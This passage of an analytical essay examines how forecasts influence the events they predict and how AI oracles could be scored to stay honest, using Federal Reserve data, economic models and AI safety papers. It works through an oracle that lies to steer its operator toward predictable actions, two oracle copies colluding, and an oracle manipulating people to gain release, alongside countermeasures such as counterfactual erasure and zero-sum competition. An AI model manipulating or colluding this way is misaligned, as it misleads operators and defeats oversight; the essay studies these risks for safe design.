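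The committee also publishes its own forecasts, which can serve as a rough comparison with the secret ones. Nunes (2013), in *Do central banks’ forecasts take into account public opinion and views?*, studied the forecasts that committee members released twice a year after reading the Green Book. The published inflation forecast was less accurate than the secret one, with a mean squared error of 0.93 compared with 0.76, although the members had the staff's figures and knew their own intentions. On average, their forecast fell between the Green Book's and the White House's. Nunes concludes that the members gave public opinion and outside views more weight than accuracy justified.

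Different people made the two forecasts, and the published one was slightly more accurate on economic growth, so this comparison doesn't show that publication makes forecasts worse. Vincent Reinhart, a former senior official at the Federal Reserve, pointed out that forecasting is not committee members' main job and that they have to answer for their decisions in a political system. An AI oracle scored only for accuracy would not have that reason to move its forecasts towards public opinion.

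The Federal Reserve is reconsidering how much to publish. Its new chair, Kevin Warsh, believes that markets pay too much attention to published forecasts and that the forecasts limit the committee's freedom to act, according to Hindustan Times' *Kevin Warsh Wants the Fed to Stop Explaining Everything*. In June 2026 he cut the committee's guidance about future interest rates and announced a review of its quarterly projections, AP's *Warsh’s gamble* (2026) reported. Analysts warned that markets could become more volatile. The review covers committee members' own projections, not the staff forecast, which was already confidential.

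### What a rate rise reveals

The committee can keep the Green Book secret, but outsiders soon see any change in interest rates. Romer and Romer tested what outsiders could learn from these changes. When the Federal Reserve raised its target rate by one percentage point, the Green Book's inflation forecast for the coming year was on average about 0.25 points above commercial forecasts. Commercial forecasters then raised their own forecasts by about 0.15 points, a little over half of that gap.

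They had good reason not to close the whole gap, because the rate rise would eventually lower inflation. They also could not easily work out what a rise usually meant, since the only Green Books they could study were more than five years old.

This leak works against the committee, because outsiders take a rate rise meant to reduce inflation as a sign that inflation will be higher than they thought. Interest rates on long-term bonds usually rose when the committee tightened policy, although standard theory predicted that they would fall because investors would expect less inflation in the long run. Romer and Romer argue that investors were reacting to what the decision revealed about the Federal Reserve's forecast.

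The argument for secrecy assumed that hiding a forecast removes the public's reaction to it, but part of the forecast can leak. In the fuel shortage, the correct report is 0.31 if the manager keeps it secret and 0.83 if she publishes it. Suppose motorists notice her holding back fuel and form a belief equal to half the secret report. The total slope is then 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, and the correct report is 0.25/0.55, or about 0.45, so secrecy still prevents most of the panic.

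The share of a forecast that leaks probably varies greatly between operators. Romer and Romer's estimates are averages, and most of their estimates of what a rate rise signals are only marginally significant. The estimates cover parts of the 1970s, 1980s and early 1990s, when outsiders relied on press reports and market trading to learn of the committee's decisions, which it began announcing only in 1994. An oracle's operator might act where nobody can see her, or do something so unusual that her competitors guess the whole forecast.

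### Why an unpredictable operator gets a biased forecast

Green Book inflation forecasts have been too high for years at a time, then too low for years. Economists usually explain such a bias as a mistake, or as a sign that forecasters dislike errors in one direction more than the other. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2024), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, offer another explanation: a forecaster who wants only to minimise squared error should bias the forecast if the policy-maker will act on it and the forecaster is unsure how strongly.

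In the model, the forecaster knows θ, the inflation rate to expect if the policy-maker does nothing. The policy-maker doesn't know θ and has to rely on the forecast, F. She has an inflation target, say 2%, and corrects a share x of the gap she sees between θ and the target. The forecaster knows the average and spread of x but not its value on this occasion, because it depends on costs and pressures that only the policy-maker knows.

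In the simplest version, she treats the forecast as if it were θ. Inflation is then

θ + x(2 − F)

plus a random error that nobody can predict. A higher forecast leads to a stronger correction and therefore lower inflation, so the forecast is partly self-defeating.

Suppose θ is 5% and the policy-maker is equally likely to do nothing (x = 0) or to correct the whole gap she sees (x = 1). The table uses these invented figures and leaves out the random error.

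| Forecast | Inflation if she does nothing | Inflation if she acts | Average inflation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 1.00 |
| 3.8% | 5.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 0.90 |
| 3.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 4.25% | 1.13 |

The 4% forecast is correct on average, but a forecast of 3.8% has the lowest expected error. A lower forecast provokes a weaker reaction, which brings the two possible outcomes closer together. Up to a point, this reduces the expected error more than being wrong on average increases it.

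An oracle scored for accuracy on yes-or-no questions has a similar incentive to make the outcome easier to predict. That incentive usually remains even if the oracle knows exactly how its reader will react, because an event with a probability of 0.6 is still uncertain. In the inflation model, however, the bias disappears if the forecaster knows x. If x were certain to be 0.5, a forecast of 4% would be correct and would also have the lowest expected error. Learning a reader's habits would therefore make an oracle's forecasts more honest in this model, although it gives an oracle more control over the reader in other settings.

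The forecaster consistently biases the forecast towards the target, so the policy-maker underestimates the problem and does less about it. In the example, average inflation ends up 0.1 points higher than with the unbiased forecast.

A policy-maker who knows how the forecaster works can undo this. Suppose she corrects either 20% or 80% of the gap, with equal probability, and θ is again 5%. If she takes forecasts at face value, the model's formulas give a best forecast of about 3.9% and average inflation of about 4.0%. If she allows for the forecaster's shading, and the forecaster allows for that, the forecast is 3.2%. From this she works out that θ is 5%, and inflation averages 3.5%. The forecast is now further from average inflation, but she has learned everything the forecaster knew. So an auditor who finds that an oracle's forecasts are always too low can't conclude from this alone that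 they misled the operator.

This mutual adjustment can fail if her reactions vary too much. The forecaster then wants to shade the forecast further whatever correction she makes, so no forecasting rule of this simple kind is stable. In the model, that can happen only if she sometimes corrects more than the whole gap.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu motivate their model with year-ahead Green Book inflation forecasts from 1974 to 2016. They looked at the changing direction of the forecasts' bias and at how much actual inflation rose for each extra point of forecast inflation. For a forecaster with no influence, that rise would ideally be one point. It was about one point from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s and again at the end of the 1990s. By the mid-2000s, higher forecasts went with lower inflation, and after that the forecasts had no detectable relationship with inflation.

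The model can produce this pattern because, if the policy-maker corrects the whole gap on average, inflation averages 2% whatever the forecast was. A forecast that seems useless in the records may therefore have been very useful to the person who acted on it.

The Green Book data don't establish that the staff shaded their forecasts, and Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu don't claim that theirs is the only explanation. Their model assumes that the staff predict how the committee will respond, but the Philadelphia Fed describes the projections as resting on an assumption about monetary policy. If the committee departed from that assumption, the forecast could miss without any shading. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu answer that the staff choose the assumption with economic conditions in mind and adjust the final figures by judgement. The staff are also people with careers and colleagues, not a system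 trained on squared error, so the data can't show whether an AI oracle would learn to shade its forecasts.

### The circularity problem

A central bank that controls inflation well can weaken a forecaster's reasons to study the economy. If everyone expects the bank to bring inflation to 2% whatever happens, a forecaster can predict 2% without doing any research. *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* (Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) models a forecaster who pays for information about the economy and a policy-maker who acts on her own information. If the policy-maker counteracts the forces acting on inflation and doesn't greatly overreact, the forecaster buys no more information than if she never intervened, and often less. Stronger or better-informed intervention reduces the amount further, as long as she doesn't overreact at all.

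In one example, the policy-maker's private information is as precise as what the public already knows, and she tries to offset all the inflation she expects. Because her information is imperfect, she removes only half of each disturbance on average. The forecaster's loss grows with the square of the forecast error, so halving the disturbances cuts the benefit of better information to a quarter. At the price in the example, a forecaster who would have bought some information without her intervention now buys none. A policy-maker who amplified the disturbances would have the opposite effect.

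Nieto-Barthaburu's policy-maker never uses the forecast, so the result describes an outside forecaster rather than an oracle that informs its operator. If the forecaster were the policy-maker's only source of information and did no research, she could not control inflation, and the forecast of 2% would stop being accurate.

Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found a similar difficulty in a proposal for meeting an inflation target. The central bank would adjust its policy until private forecasters predicted inflation at the target. They concluded that strict targeting of this kind is typically inconsistent with a rational expectations equilibrium, in which forecasts correctly account for the policy they lead to.

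For example, suppose inflation is heading for either 5% or 1%, and forecasters know which but the bank does not. The bank promises to do whatever brings the forecast to 2%. If forecasters believe this will work, they predict 2% in both cases. The bank then sees the same forecast and acts the same way in both cases, so inflation ends up four points higher in one than in the other, and the forecast must be wrong in at least one. The bank has tried to remove the differences between forecasts, which were its only source of information.

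The bank can avoid this problem by correcting only part of the gap. Under the simple rule from the inflation model, with x = 0.5, the correct forecasts are 4% and about 1.3%, so the bank can easily tell the two cases apart. A stronger reaction moves inflation closer to the target but also narrows the difference between the forecasts. With x = 9, the correct forecasts are 2.3% and 1.9%, and a forecast error of 0.1 points would move inflation by 0.9 points. Bernanke and Woodford likewise warn that policies close to strict targeting are likely to work badly. They add that rules based on forecasts are especially likely to have more than one equilibrium, much as the founder's startup had more than one correct forecast.

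Bernanke and Woodford advise that a central bank may learn from private forecasts but must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy. Similarly, an oracle's forecasts could become uninformative, even with the operator as their only reader, if she tried to cancel whatever it predicted and had no other source of information. This is an inference, since Bernanke and Woodford studied private-sector forecasts in a whole economy. It also depends on how much power she has, because the forecasts would still be informative if she could correct only half of the gap between the predicted outcome and her target.

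### An unchanging prediction that became more accurate

Central bank records can't separate a forecast's effect from everything else that moves inflation. Experiments can isolate the effect of a prediction, although the stakes are much lower. Naito and Shirado ran four experiments with 1,305 participants in total. Three used the game with two boxes, in which a supposed prediction had already settled what Box B held and taking Box A as well always added $1. In the first experiment, with 200 people, 41% gave up the certain dollar when they thought an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when they thought a random wheel had decided what Box B held.

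The second experiment, with 601 people, also tested whether talking to the AI made a difference. Some participants first had an eight-exchange conversation with a chatbot that Naito and Shirado had instructed to make them feel understood and to end by telling them that it knew what they would do next. Of these, 42% gave up the dollar, compared with 45% of those who had only read that an AI had predicted their choice, so believing that a prediction existed was enough to influence people without any attempt at persuasion.

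Participants estimated that the AI would be right about 62% of the time, though nobody had told them how accurate it was. Those who gave up the dollar didn't have noticeably more faith in the AI than those who took it. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups reasoned differently from the same belief: some treated their choice as evidence of what the AI had already predicted, while others saw that their choice could no longer change what was in the box.

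The third experiment used imaginary situations. In one, a company had already decided whether to offer the participant a job, based on a prediction of whether they would interview elsewhere. Turning down another interview could no longer improve their chances, but some participants did it anyway. Across three such situations, participants gave up the free opportunity 27% of the time after an AI's prediction, 37% after a human expert's and 11% with no prediction. So human predictions have this effect too, and an operator might defer to a human forecaster at least as much as to an AI.

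In the fourth experiment, the one with five rounds, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because participants adapted to predictions that never changed. The prediction was always "only Box B" for 100 of the 201 participants and "both boxes" for the other 101. By the last round, it was right for about 69% of the "both boxes" group and about half of the "only Box B" group.

Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy averaged 57.6% and did not rise as its record improved. Naito and Shirado worry more about outside observers, who might conclude from the improving record that the AI was getting better at prediction. An auditor who judged an oracle by its record with one operator could make the same mistake. The record may have improved because the operator adapted to the oracle rather than because the oracle learned about her.

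The experiments are weaker evidence about how an operator would respond to a particular forecast. Participants learned what the AI had predicted only after they had chosen, whereas an operator reads the forecast first. They were online volunteers with a few dollars at stake, who made no forecasts and no decisions for anyone else, and the supposed AI made no real predictions. Participants chose alone, so the results show that a prediction can change a person's behaviour without a crowd to react to. But no experiment gave the same prediction to a group, so the results don't show whether an audience would have weakened or strengthened the effect.

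## Does asking what each action would bring protect the operator?

Asking what each action would bring protects the operator only partly. It stops an oracle from influencing the outcome of the action she takes, as long as nobody else reacts to the forecast. But the oracle can still influence which action she takes, and an oracle that aims for the best accuracy score can improve that score by steering her towards a bad one.

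The Federal Reserve's staff base their forecast on an assumption about interest rates, which partly spares them from predicting how the committee will respond. An oracle could go further and give its operator a set of conditional forecasts, one for each action she might take. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which forecasts global temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution.

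### Forecasts that stay correct whatever the operator does

When the hospital's chief executive asked only whether the maternity ward would close, the correct secret answer, 0.63, had to allow for her reaction to it. Suppose she instead asks how likely closure is if she replaces every midwife who leaves, and how likely it is if she replaces none. The answers are 0.25 and 0.85. She reacts to them by choosing one of the two actions, and her choice doesn't change how likely closure is under either.

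Conditional forecasts also help when no single report can be correct, as with the epidemic forecast that policy makers always make false by responding to it. "Many cases without social distancing, few cases with it" is true whichever policy they choose.

Learning also becomes easier. The forecaster who learned by trial and error never settled on a report for the landlord. If the forecaster instead records how often shops survive with and without a rent cut, the figures settle at 0.75 and 0.25, and acting on them doesn't change them. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that fitting the forecasts once is enough, provided the operator always has some chance of taking each action.

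They state the condition for all this as

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

Here Y is the outcome, A is the action, F is the forecast, and do(F) means that the forecaster issues F. The condition is that once the action is fixed, the forecast doesn't change the outcome's probabilities. It holds if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the action. Boeken and colleagues also prove a converse. If we know only which things affect which, but not how, we can't be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists unless every path from the forecast to the outcome runs through the action.

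The paper doesn't discuss the size of the audience, but its theorem implies that the condition can hold if only the operator reads the forecast, and that it generally fails if other readers also affect the outcome.

Suppose the chief executive publishes both figures, and residents campaign in proportion to the higher one. With their slope of −0.3, the chance of closure if she replaces nobody is 0.85 − 0.3c, where c is the published figure for that action. The correct value of c is 0.85/1.3, or about 0.65. The campaign also lowers the chance of closure if she replaces everyone, from 0.25 to about 0.05. The oracle must again look for a fixed point, and a wrong figure would again change the outcome.

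In principle, the oracle could treat the residents' campaign as part of the action and give four forecasts, for hiring and not hiring, each with and without a campaign. But the chief executive can't choose whether residents campaign, and a yes-or-no label hides large differences in how strong a campaign is. A single reader is therefore safer than a large audience for this kind of influence.

Even with a single reader, a forecast can still influence the outcome if she describes her options too loosely. *Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson, gives the example of a professor who asks about nearby restaurants without specifying what to order at each. After reading a forecast of an unenjoyable meal, the professor may order something cheaper, which changes the meal. Similarly, a chief executive who reads that a recruitment campaign will probably fail may run it half-heartedly.

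The condition also fails if something else affects both her choice and the outcome. Suppose she usually freezes hiring only after regional officials have told her privately that the ward will close. Many wards in the records will have closed after a hiring freeze, but the freeze didn't cause all of those closures. An oracle that learned from these records would overstate the harm of a freeze.

### A lie that nobody tests

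Suppose an operator can take action A, which succeeds with probability 0.6, or action B, which succeeds with probability 0.1. She takes whichever the oracle forecasts is more likely to succeed. The developers score only the forecast for the action she takes, because nobody can observe what would have happened had she taken the other.

If the oracle is honest, the operator takes A, and the oracle's expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the oracle reports that A has no chance of success and is honest about B, she takes B, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The lie cuts the oracle's loss by more than half, but it also cuts the operator's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1.

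An auditor who compared the forecasts in her records with the outcomes wouldn't detect the lie, because the forecast for B is exactly right and she never tries A. Boeken and colleagues describe the same problem with traffic forecasts. If traffic on Route A is hard to predict, a forecaster can gain by announcing a terrible jam there, so that every driver takes the more predictable Route B.

The oracle in this example gains from whichever action has a chance of success further from 0.5, whether that action is likely to succeed or to fail. If B succeeded with probability 0.95, honesty would suit both the oracle and the operator. When A's chance of success is 0.6, their interests conflict only if B's is below 0.4.

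An operator with a different decision rule can also receive a false forecast for the action she does take. Suppose B is much cheaper, so she chooses it whenever its forecast is at least 0.15. The oracle can report 0.15 instead of 0.1, which adds only 0.0025 to its loss on B and lets it avoid being scored on A. Boeken and colleagues prove that, unless we assume something about how the operator chooses, ordinary scoring rules can reward a false forecast for the action she takes, even though each action's outcome does not depend on the forecast.

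Only an oracle that chooses its forecasts by their expected score would tell these lies, and many training methods don't produce one. But an honest oracle can make a related mistake. If it starts out believing that A never succeeds, the operator will never try A, so no data will correct the belief.

### What Othman and Sandholm ruled out

Economists call the person who asks for forecasts the principal and the forecaster the expert. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm studied a principal who consults one expert and always takes the action whose forecast she likes best. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule can ensure both that she takes the action she would prefer if she knew the truth, and that the expert is honest about that action and gains nothing by lying about the others.

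A symmetric scoring rule gives the same score if we swap the labels "success" and "failure". The Brier score is symmetric, so an action with a 0.1 chance of success is worth as much to the oracle as one with a 0.9 chance, and both are worth more than one with a 0.6 chance. The score doesn't depend on which outcome the operator wants, so it can't give the oracle a reason to help her get it.

The theorem assumes a fairly harmless expert, whose only interest in the decision is the score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) drops this assumption and develops scoring rules for experts who want the principal to make a particular decision. An oracle that plans across answers could be such an expert, because the operator's decision affects which questions she asks next.

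Consulting more forecasters doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) imagine a company that must choose between investing in solar and wind energy. It runs a market that pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. The current forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

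If he says so, the company invests in wind, and he earns nothing because he hasn't improved the forecast for wind. If he also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which he believes is the worse investment, and he can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

Researchers have proposed several ways around the impossibility result, each of which gives up one of its assumptions.

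### Choosing at random

Instead of always taking the action that looks best, the operator can choose at random, giving every action some probability above zero. Chen and colleagues prove that if she then divides the expert's score by the probability of the action she took, the expert has a strict incentive to be honest about every action.

Suppose she takes the action with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. If the oracle is honest, its expected loss is

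0.95 × (0.24/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.09/0.05) = 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33

The probabilities cancel, so the oracle's score no longer depends on which action the operator favours. If the oracle reports A as 0, its average loss when she takes A is 0.60, and the total rises to 0.69.

| Scoring method | Expected loss if honest | Expected loss if A is reported as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier loss, no reweighting | 0.23 | 0.12 |
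| Brier loss divided by the action's probability | 0.33 | 0.69 |

As the first row shows, occasional random choices aren't enough without the reweighting. The operator catches the oracle's lie about A 5% of the time, but the oracle gains from it the other 95%.

In this example, the randomness lowers her chance of success only slightly, from 0.6 to 0.575. The harm is much greater if one of the options is a disaster. Chen and colleagues show that every action needs some chance of being chosen, so she must sometimes be willing to take the worst one. A head of government can't credibly promise to start a war if a die lands on a certain number, and if the oracle expects her to ignore the die, it no longer has a reason to be honest about that option.

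The operator can make a terrible option very unlikely, but the penalty then has to be very large. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the loss must be multiplied by 1,000. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that a human decision maker may not know the exact probabilities she assigns to her actions, and that training an AI this way requires more data as the probabilities shrink. If a leader makes twenty comparable decisions in a decade and departs from the favoured action 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that she never departs from it.

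Many separate operators would provide some of this variety without a die. If 1,000 hospitals each chose between A and B, and 50 of them took A despite a forecast that it had no chance of success, about 30 would succeed. The lie would then be obvious, though ordinary scoring might still reward the oracle for it. A sole operator who makes one decision at a time has no such way to catch the lie.

Boeken and colleagues propose another way of removing the reward for predictability. They would score only the squared error of the report and leave out the part of the Brier loss that measures unpredictability. The operator doesn't know the true probability, but she can estimate the error from repeated outcomes. For an action that she took n times, the estimate is

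(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

where r is the share of successes and p is the forecast. The second term corrects for the gap that chance alone would produce. With a forecast of 0.1 and two successes in ten attempts, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.018, or about −0.008. A single estimate can be negative, but on average it equals the true squared error.

This method doesn't require the outcome to be independent of the forecast, so it can work when others read the forecast, provided that a correct forecast exists. But the operator needs at least two outcomes for each action she takes, which rules out one-time decisions. The method also gives the oracle no incentive to report truthfully on an action she doesn't take. Reporting A as 0 and B as 0.1 has an expected penalty of zero, the same as reporting honestly.

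### Giving the oracle a share in the result

The operator can instead give up symmetry and reward the oracle when she gets what she wants. If the oracle earns one point for a success and none for a failure, steering her to A earns it 0.6 points on average and steering her to B earns it 0.1.

This simple reward makes the oracle recommend the right action but gives it no reason to report the right number, since it would earn just as much by claiming that A was certain to succeed. Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that the operator can also get an honest number by offering the oracle shares in her project at a range of prices.

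Suppose each share pays £1 if the project succeeds, and the operator offers one share at 1p, one at 2p and so on up to £1. If the oracle recommends A, a share is worth 60p on average, so the oracle buys every share priced up to about 60p. Its purchases reveal its forecast of 0.6, and its expected profit is £17.70. If it recommends B, it buys shares only up to about 10p, and its expected profit is 45p. The oracle therefore does best by recommending A and revealing A's chances honestly.

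Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper scoring rule for this setting works essentially like such a sale of shares. These rules can strictly reward honesty about the recommended action and its expected value to the operator, but not about any other feature of the outcome, such as how much the result might vary. A rule that rewarded accuracy about those features would give the oracle a reason to recommend actions with predictable results. Suppose the best action leads to four equally likely outcomes and another leads to a bad outcome for certain. On a version of the Brier score where higher is better, an oracle that forecasts honestly would expect to score 0.25 if it recommended the best action and 1 if it recommended the bad one.

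Boeken and colleagues add an assumption that lets the operator get more information out of the oracle. If she knows that any two actions differ in expected value by more than some amount, she can add an accuracy bonus no larger than that amount, which is too small to make a worse action attractive to the oracle. In the two-action example, the gap is 0.5. A bonus of 0.4 × (1 − Brier loss) gives the oracle an expected 0.90 points for honest advice to take A and at most 0.46 for steering her to B. If she multiplied by 5 instead of 0.4, the oracle would score higher by steering her to B. So the protection depends on her knowing roughly how far apart her options are in expected value before she asks about them.

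The biggest drawback is that the chief executive has to specify what she wants. *Joint Scoring Rules* says this is often difficult, and that the method can fail if an outcome changes what she wants or her ability to report it honestly. If an oracle earns a point whenever she declares a success, it gains from anything that makes her declare one, including a flattering account of a failure.

This remedy also gives the oracle a stake in events, which a system that only answers questions was meant to lack. If the operator wants something harmful, the oracle does best by helping her get it. With a wider audience, the oracle also has a reason to mislead everyone else. Suppose it earns a point if the maternity ward stays open, and residents read its published forecasts. It could then gain by exaggerating the danger, because a more alarming forecast would lead more residents to campaign. This is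 consistent with Boeken and colleagues' results, in which a reward tied to the operator's goals keeps serving those goals whoever reads the forecast, but guarantees a correct forecast only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through her action.

### Making two oracles compete

Hudson's own remedy keeps the symmetric scoring rule and the operator's freedom to take the best action, but uses at least two oracles. With two, each one's score is the other's loss minus its own:

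score of oracle 1 = loss of oracle 2 − loss of oracle 1

When one oracle's score rises, the other's falls. If the operator takes an action that is easier to predict, both oracles' prediction losses fall by the same amount and their scores don't change. So neither oracle has a reason to steer her towards predictable or unpredictable actions.

The operator also needs a rule for when an action's two forecasts disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, the operator judges each action by the more favourable forecast. The table applies this rule to the same two actions.

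| Oracle 1's forecasts for A and B | Oracle 2's forecasts for A and B | Action taken | Score of oracle 1 | Score of oracle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1 | A | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.1 | B | −0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.1 | B | 0 | 0 |

An oracle that understates A or overstates B loses to an honest rival. In the last row, both oracles lie and neither loses, but either could gain 0.36 by switching to the truth, so this isn't stable. Hudson proves that when no oracle can do better by changing its own forecasts (an equilibrium), the operator takes the action she truly prefers and both oracles are honest about it. With two oracles, this also holds for most ordinary kinds of preference if she averages their forecasts.

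Hudson also proves that if the scoring is symmetric, only a zero-sum rule like this one can meet Othman and Sandholm's standard. Developers are therefore unlikely to create the right incentive unless they build it in deliberately.

The oracles still have no strict reason to be honest about actions that the operator is certain not to take. She can get honest forecasts for more of these actions by choosing partly at random. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' approach, she needs to randomise only among actions she would be willing to take if she knew the truth, so she never has to risk a disaster.

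Competition also makes it practical to describe actions in detail, which solves the problem in the restaurant example. The operator can split her options into two groups, ask what would happen if she continued with each, and repeat with the better group. With 1,000 options, this takes about ten comparisons. She can reduce this to one comparison by first having an oracle predict which option she will choose, then comparing that option with all the rest.

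### What the experiments tested

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker with random preferences usually favoured the actions with better forecasts. Hudson rewarded the models during training for influencing the decision, to give them every opportunity to learn manipulation.

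Models trained without competition became the most accurate about the action the decision maker took. Their overall accuracy across all the actions improved at first but then got much worse, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Models trained on the zero-sum score kept improving on both measures, and so did the decision maker's results.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model removed this behaviour faster and more completely than training in which forecasts did not influence the decision. Competition between identical predictions did about as well as that training. The main findings held under several changes to the design, including using the Brier score and averaging the forecasts.

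These experiments show that the incentive can work when a learning algorithm follows it directly. They involved no human operator and no real events. Each training update held the rival's prediction fixed, so the two sides could not cooperate.

### Could the two oracles collude?

If the two oracles care only about their scores, they gain nothing by colluding, because their scores always add up to zero. This also holds over a long series of questions, so planning ahead doesn't give them a shared reason to mislead the operator.

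The danger comes from oracles that have goals besides accuracy. Suppose both prefer, because of such a goal, that the operator take B. If both report A as 0, the operator takes B and each oracle still scores zero. The only incentive against this is the 0.36 that either could gain by reporting A honestly while the other lies. That incentive may have little effect on two copies of the same model. If each expects the other to do whatever it does, it compares both being honest with both lying, and it scores zero either way. This reasoning follows from the scoring formula, and Hudson's experiments didn't test it.

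Using oracles from different developers would make such coordination harder, but Hudson's theorems assume that all the oracles know the same true probabilities. Suppose oracle 2 knows nothing about the two actions and always answers 0.5, so its loss is always 0.25. The operator averages the two forecasts. If oracle 1 is honest, she takes A, and oracle 1 scores 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01. If oracle 1 reports A as 0, the averages are 0.25 for A and 0.3 for B, so she takes B and oracle 1 scores 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. Because oracle 2's loss is the same for both actions, it no longer cancels the reward for predictability. The operator therefore needs two oracles that know the same things but don't act together. Using copies of one model is the easiest way to get oracles with the same knowledge, but copies are also the most likely to act together.

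## Can the choice among self-fulfilling answers be taken away from the oracle?

Designers can take this choice away from the oracle, but doing so has drawbacks. An oracle trained only on answers that nobody reads has a single correct answer, but that answer describes a world in which the operator never received it. A separate program can choose among the self-fulfilling answers, but then the outcome depends on whoever writes the program's rules. The oracle can also report a range that a mathematical rule fixes in advance, but the reader must then decide what to do with it.

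### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, cares only about its reward, and knows at least one answer that would lead people to release it from confinement. Release would earn it the highest possible reward, so an ordinary oracle would give that answer. If the operator always switched the oracle off before anyone read its answer, the oracle would have no reason to manipulate people or to be useful.

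Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, relies on a random draw after each answer. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then shows people the answer. Occasionally it erases the answer instead, so that nobody ever sees it. An automated program keeps a hidden copy, waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

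Here o is the answer, F is the quantity the oracle was asked about, S is the scoring rule, and I is 1 if the system erased the answer and 0 otherwise. The best answer is the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. The oracle gains no reward from manipulating readers, because people see an answer only when its reward is already set to zero. This protection depends on an automated scorer that the oracle can't manipulate.

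In the linear model, erasure reduces the slope to zero for every answer that counts towards the score. The oracle can then improve its score only by being accurate, not by making the event more predictable. Cutting the readers to one doesn't do this, because the operator's slope remains. For the maternity ward, secrecy raised the total slope from 0.3 to 0.6 and the best-scoring report to 1. If the developers score only erased answers, the best-scoring report is 0.25, however many people read the unscored ones.

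Erasure also gives the oracle a correct answer where there was none. The landlord who rescues a shop when closure looks likely makes any report she reads wrong. If she never reads the report, the chance of closure is 0.75, so the oracle learns to answer 0.75.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the procedure by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the predictions, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If investors and customers saw a prediction, they reacted to it, and the company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted one. So if a company would have earned 6 and its published prediction was also 6, it earned 7.8.

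The network learned only from erased predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the published ones. By the formula, a perfectly trained network would underestimate each published company's profit by 30% of the original figure, giving a mean squared error of about 19. The self-fulfilling prediction for the company in the example would have been 10.5. The experiment shows that the procedure teaches the intended answer. It didn't test whether erasure would restrain an oracle that could plan or manipulate people, because the network could do neither.

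### An answer about a world without the answer

Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer assumes nobody reads it, which is false once people do. If the ward's chief executive reads the answer of 0.25, she replaces fewer midwives and the chance of closure rises to 0.40. The error of 0.15 is again the slope multiplied by the change in what readers believe, however many readers there are.

But a sole operator can use such an answer better than a crowd can, because she can treat it as a forecast of what will happen if she carries on as if she hadn't asked. If she keeps replacing every midwife, 0.25 is still right. A motorist who reads a counterfactual forecast of a fuel shortage can't keep it accurate by carrying on as usual, because other motorists may change what they do.

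For warnings, the false assumption is often an advantage. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. A landlord who reads that the shop has a 0.75 chance of closing, and cuts the rent, has received the warning she needed. The answer is less helpful to a landlord who helps only shops that are likely to survive. She reads that the shop has a 0.25 chance of surviving, does nothing, and never learns that a report of 0.75 would also have been correct.

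Erasure also has a drawback, which grows with the operator's power. If the system erases 1% of answers, a head of government who asks 300 questions a year must make about three decisions without an answer, and she can't choose which. She could exempt the most important questions, but the oracle would then never receive a score on them. Three scored answers a year are also very little to learn from, so the oracle would have to learn mainly from other people's questions.

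The operator also has to choose questions carefully. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work gets a useful answer only if people try the treatment after the oracle's answer is erased unread. A government that asks whether a reform will succeed must likewise sometimes enact the reform without reading the forecast.

Holtman proposes a version in which no answer is withheld. The oracle chooses its answer using a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen, but in reality the system shows them the answer. The oracle therefore has to predict how people would react to a blank screen, even though its records contain no such case. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received answers to unrelated questions, since those answers told them as little about the question at hand as a blank screen would.

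### When several oracles answer the same question

An operator who gets a blank screen will be tempted to ask another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this because the first oracle might anticipate it and forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

The linear model shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the ward's chief executive has two counterfactual oracles, and a separate random draw erases 1% of each one's answers. When she loses one oracle's answer, she almost always reads the other's and reacts to that. If both oracles learn to give the same answer, q, it settles where

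q = 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.99 × q

The solution is about 0.62, almost the same as the self-fulfilling answer of 0.63 that she would get without erasure. If one draw erased both answers, both oracles would learn to report 0.25.

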